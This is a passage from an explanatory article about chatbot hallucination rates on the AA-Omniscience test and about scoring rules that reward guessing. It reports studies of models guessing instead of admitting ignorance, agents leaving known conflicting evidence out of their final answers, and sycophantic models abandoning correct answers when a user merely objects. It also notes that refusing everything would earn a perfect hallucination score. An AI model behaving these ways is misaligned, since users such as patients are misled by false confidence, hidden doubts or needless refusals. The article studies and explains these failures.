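If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines to answer the other 15, its rate is 20/40, or 50%. The rate covers only the 40 questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

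In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, compared Google's new model with others, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns of the table are calculations of how often a plain answer would be right if every model could correctly answer 50% or 80% of the questions and gave no partly right answers.

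| Model | Hallucination rate | Plain answers right, if it can answer 50% | Plain answers right, if it can answer 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% | 99% |

So a patient with a hard question should treat a plain answer very differently depending on which chatbot wrote it, even if the sentences look alike.

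The models differ in knowledge, and more knowledge can make up for a lot of guessing. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That makes its hallucination rate about 57%, close to Astra's. But it gets about 87% of the questions it tries to answer right.

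A low rate, on the other hand, doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. The third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, judging by its name.

The rate also doesn't show whether the refusals were necessary, which a user would want to know. If the chatbot in the first example refused to answer instead of hedging, it would get 72 questions right and 8 wrong, and refuse 20. Its hallucination rate would be 8/28, or 29%, but that figure wouldn't show that it could have answered 8 of the refused questions correctly. The test is therefore better at showing how reliable a model's plain answers are than how reliable its admissions are.

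These habits change with each release, so users can't easily learn them from experience. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. (Artificial Analysis later removed the easiest questions from the test, so Astra's newer rate of 59% doesn't show that the model got worse.) Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗* (2026), a Chinese business article, notes that Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, which were released about two weeks apart. Settings also matter, since Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort.

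Companies also use the term for other measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. Both figures could be accurate. For example, a model that answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly, gets 3% wrong and declines the rest has an error rate of 3%, but it has guessed on 60% of the questions it couldn't answer.

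### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, attributes much of this guessing to how developers grade models. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the argument, most tests reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training.

The reasoning is the same as for a student taking an exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that is 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from saying "I don't know". Guessing is better at any confidence above zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, it added that such grading gives the same incentive to the companies that train the models.

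A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer and p the number of points it loses if it is wrong. The expected score from answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × p

"I don't know" still earns 0, so answering pays only when c is greater than (1 − c) × p. Rearranging gives

c > p / (1 + p)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points it should be more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%.

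The right penalty depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. A user may accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right about how long to boil an egg, but would want much more certainty about the dose of a medicine. Jackson and colleagues consider a penalty of half a point, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to 33%, because the full penalty favors models that refuse too much. On the original test, a model that refused everything would have ranked fourth out of 36.

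Combining several scores can create stranger incentives. Artificial Analysis also ranks models on an overall index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and refuses 9, roughly like Claude Fable 5.2. It earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it turned one refusal into a correct answer, its total would fall to 10.00, because the 12 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it failed to get right, which would raise its hallucination rate. For a model that got 40 right and 36 wrong, the same formula would reward answering whenever its estimated chance of being right was above about 63%. The effects are tiny, but training a model to maximise this index would not produce one whose answers simply reflect its knowledge.

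Thresholds also teach a model only when to stay silent. Under a penalty of 1, a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure should both give a plain answer. To get informative hedges, a developer could score the model's stated confidence. A common penalty is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is really 70% sure and says so, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it claims 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. The expected penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence matches the real one.

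Tenney and colleagues found that people penalize overconfident witnesses in a similar way, but a chatbot's user can penalize false confidence only if she discovers the error.

### When the evidence contradicts the model

The models in AA-Omniscience answer from memory. Chatbots increasingly look things up, so they may find evidence against the answer they would have given. They could then change that answer or warn the user that the matter is uncertain.

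Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied this in AI agents, systems in which a language model searches the web and uses other tools over many steps. They tested five combinations of model and software, with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer the newest. When a question came with two passages that contradicted each other, every combination's accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower than when the passages agreed with each other and with the truth. For the agent using GPT-5, accuracy fell from 58% to 3%.

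For the other tasks, which required long searches, Sun and colleagues chose questions on which the model had started out confident and wrong. They had another model check whether the agent noticed a conflict during the search and whether its final answer mentioned any remaining uncertainty.

Noticing a conflict often didn't lead to an admission. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very good at recognising conflicts during one set of searches, but its wrong final answers often left them out. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the first mention of the right one usually came in the first tenth of the work. A user who read only the final answer would not know that the agent had come across the right one.

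More accurate agents also flagged a smaller share of their errors. The least accurate agents acknowledged some doubt in about 38% of their wrong answers, compared with under 10% for the most accurate. The evidence for this trend is weak because accurate agents make few errors. The margin of error on the study's highest accuracy, 82%, is so wide that the figure must come from only about 11 tasks, two of which the agent got wrong. The agents also differed in much more than accuracy, so accuracy may not explain the trend.

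Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, the instruction raised the share of wrong answers that carried a warning from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models could evidently express doubt but seldom did so without it. However, GPT-5's accuracy score on these questions fell from 30.1 to 23.2, and most of the other agents also lost some accuracy.

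This is about as good as the 60% in the first worked example. That example also specified that 10% of right answers carried a hedge, but Sun and colleagues counted warnings only on wrong answers. GPT-5's warnings would be useful if the instruction made it hedge on 10% of its right answers, but at 60% they wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and users would have lost accuracy without gaining anything.

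### Giving in to the user

A chatbot may also take back an answer because the user objects to it. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when the user merely questioned them. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when it came from a user in conversation than when they judged the two positions side by side. So the models' concessions depended on who seemed to be objecting as well as on the argument.

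The same arithmetic that applies to hedges shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a nervous patient replies "I don't think that's right" to every answer. The chatbot withdraws 90% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones:

| | Withdrawn | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong at first | 18 | 2 |

The chatbot retracts 58 answers, 40 of which were correct. Even if it replaces the other 18 with correct answers, the patient ends up with 58 correct answers instead of 80. She would have done better not to object, even though the chatbot was nearly twice as likely to retract a wrong answer as a correct one.

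This chatbot gives four right answers for every wrong one, so most of its retractions will be correct only if it is more than four times as likely to withdraw a wrong answer as a right one. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it would have to be more than 19 times as likely. As models become more accurate, the same tendency to give in does more harm, because there are more correct answers to withdraw.

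If the patient objects that the rash has spread and she now has a fever, she has given the chatbot new facts, and a good doctor would reconsider too. But if she only says she disagrees, a chatbot that always gives in is repeating her own opinion, and its apology makes that sound like a second opinion.

A chatbot's refusal to concede is no better as evidence if it would have refused in any case. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5 never conceded, whether its assigned answer was right or wrong. A developer can push a model toward always conceding or never conceding, and at either extreme its reaction to an objection is no evidence of whether its answer is right.

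Users may find it hard to tell a reversal under pressure from a real correction. Many of Sen and Lee's participants took Drew's unprompted correction as a sign of honesty. If people give the same credit to a chatbot that merely backs down, they will reward it for abandoning correct answers, and a company that trains its chatbot on their ratings will make it back down more often.

The patient can check for this herself by objecting to the new diagnosis, again without giving a reason, after the chatbot has changed its answer from an allergy to an infection. If it goes back to the allergy, both retractions reflected only her tone and are not evidence about the diagnosis. If it keeps to the infection and points to something visible in the photograph, she or a doctor can check that claim.
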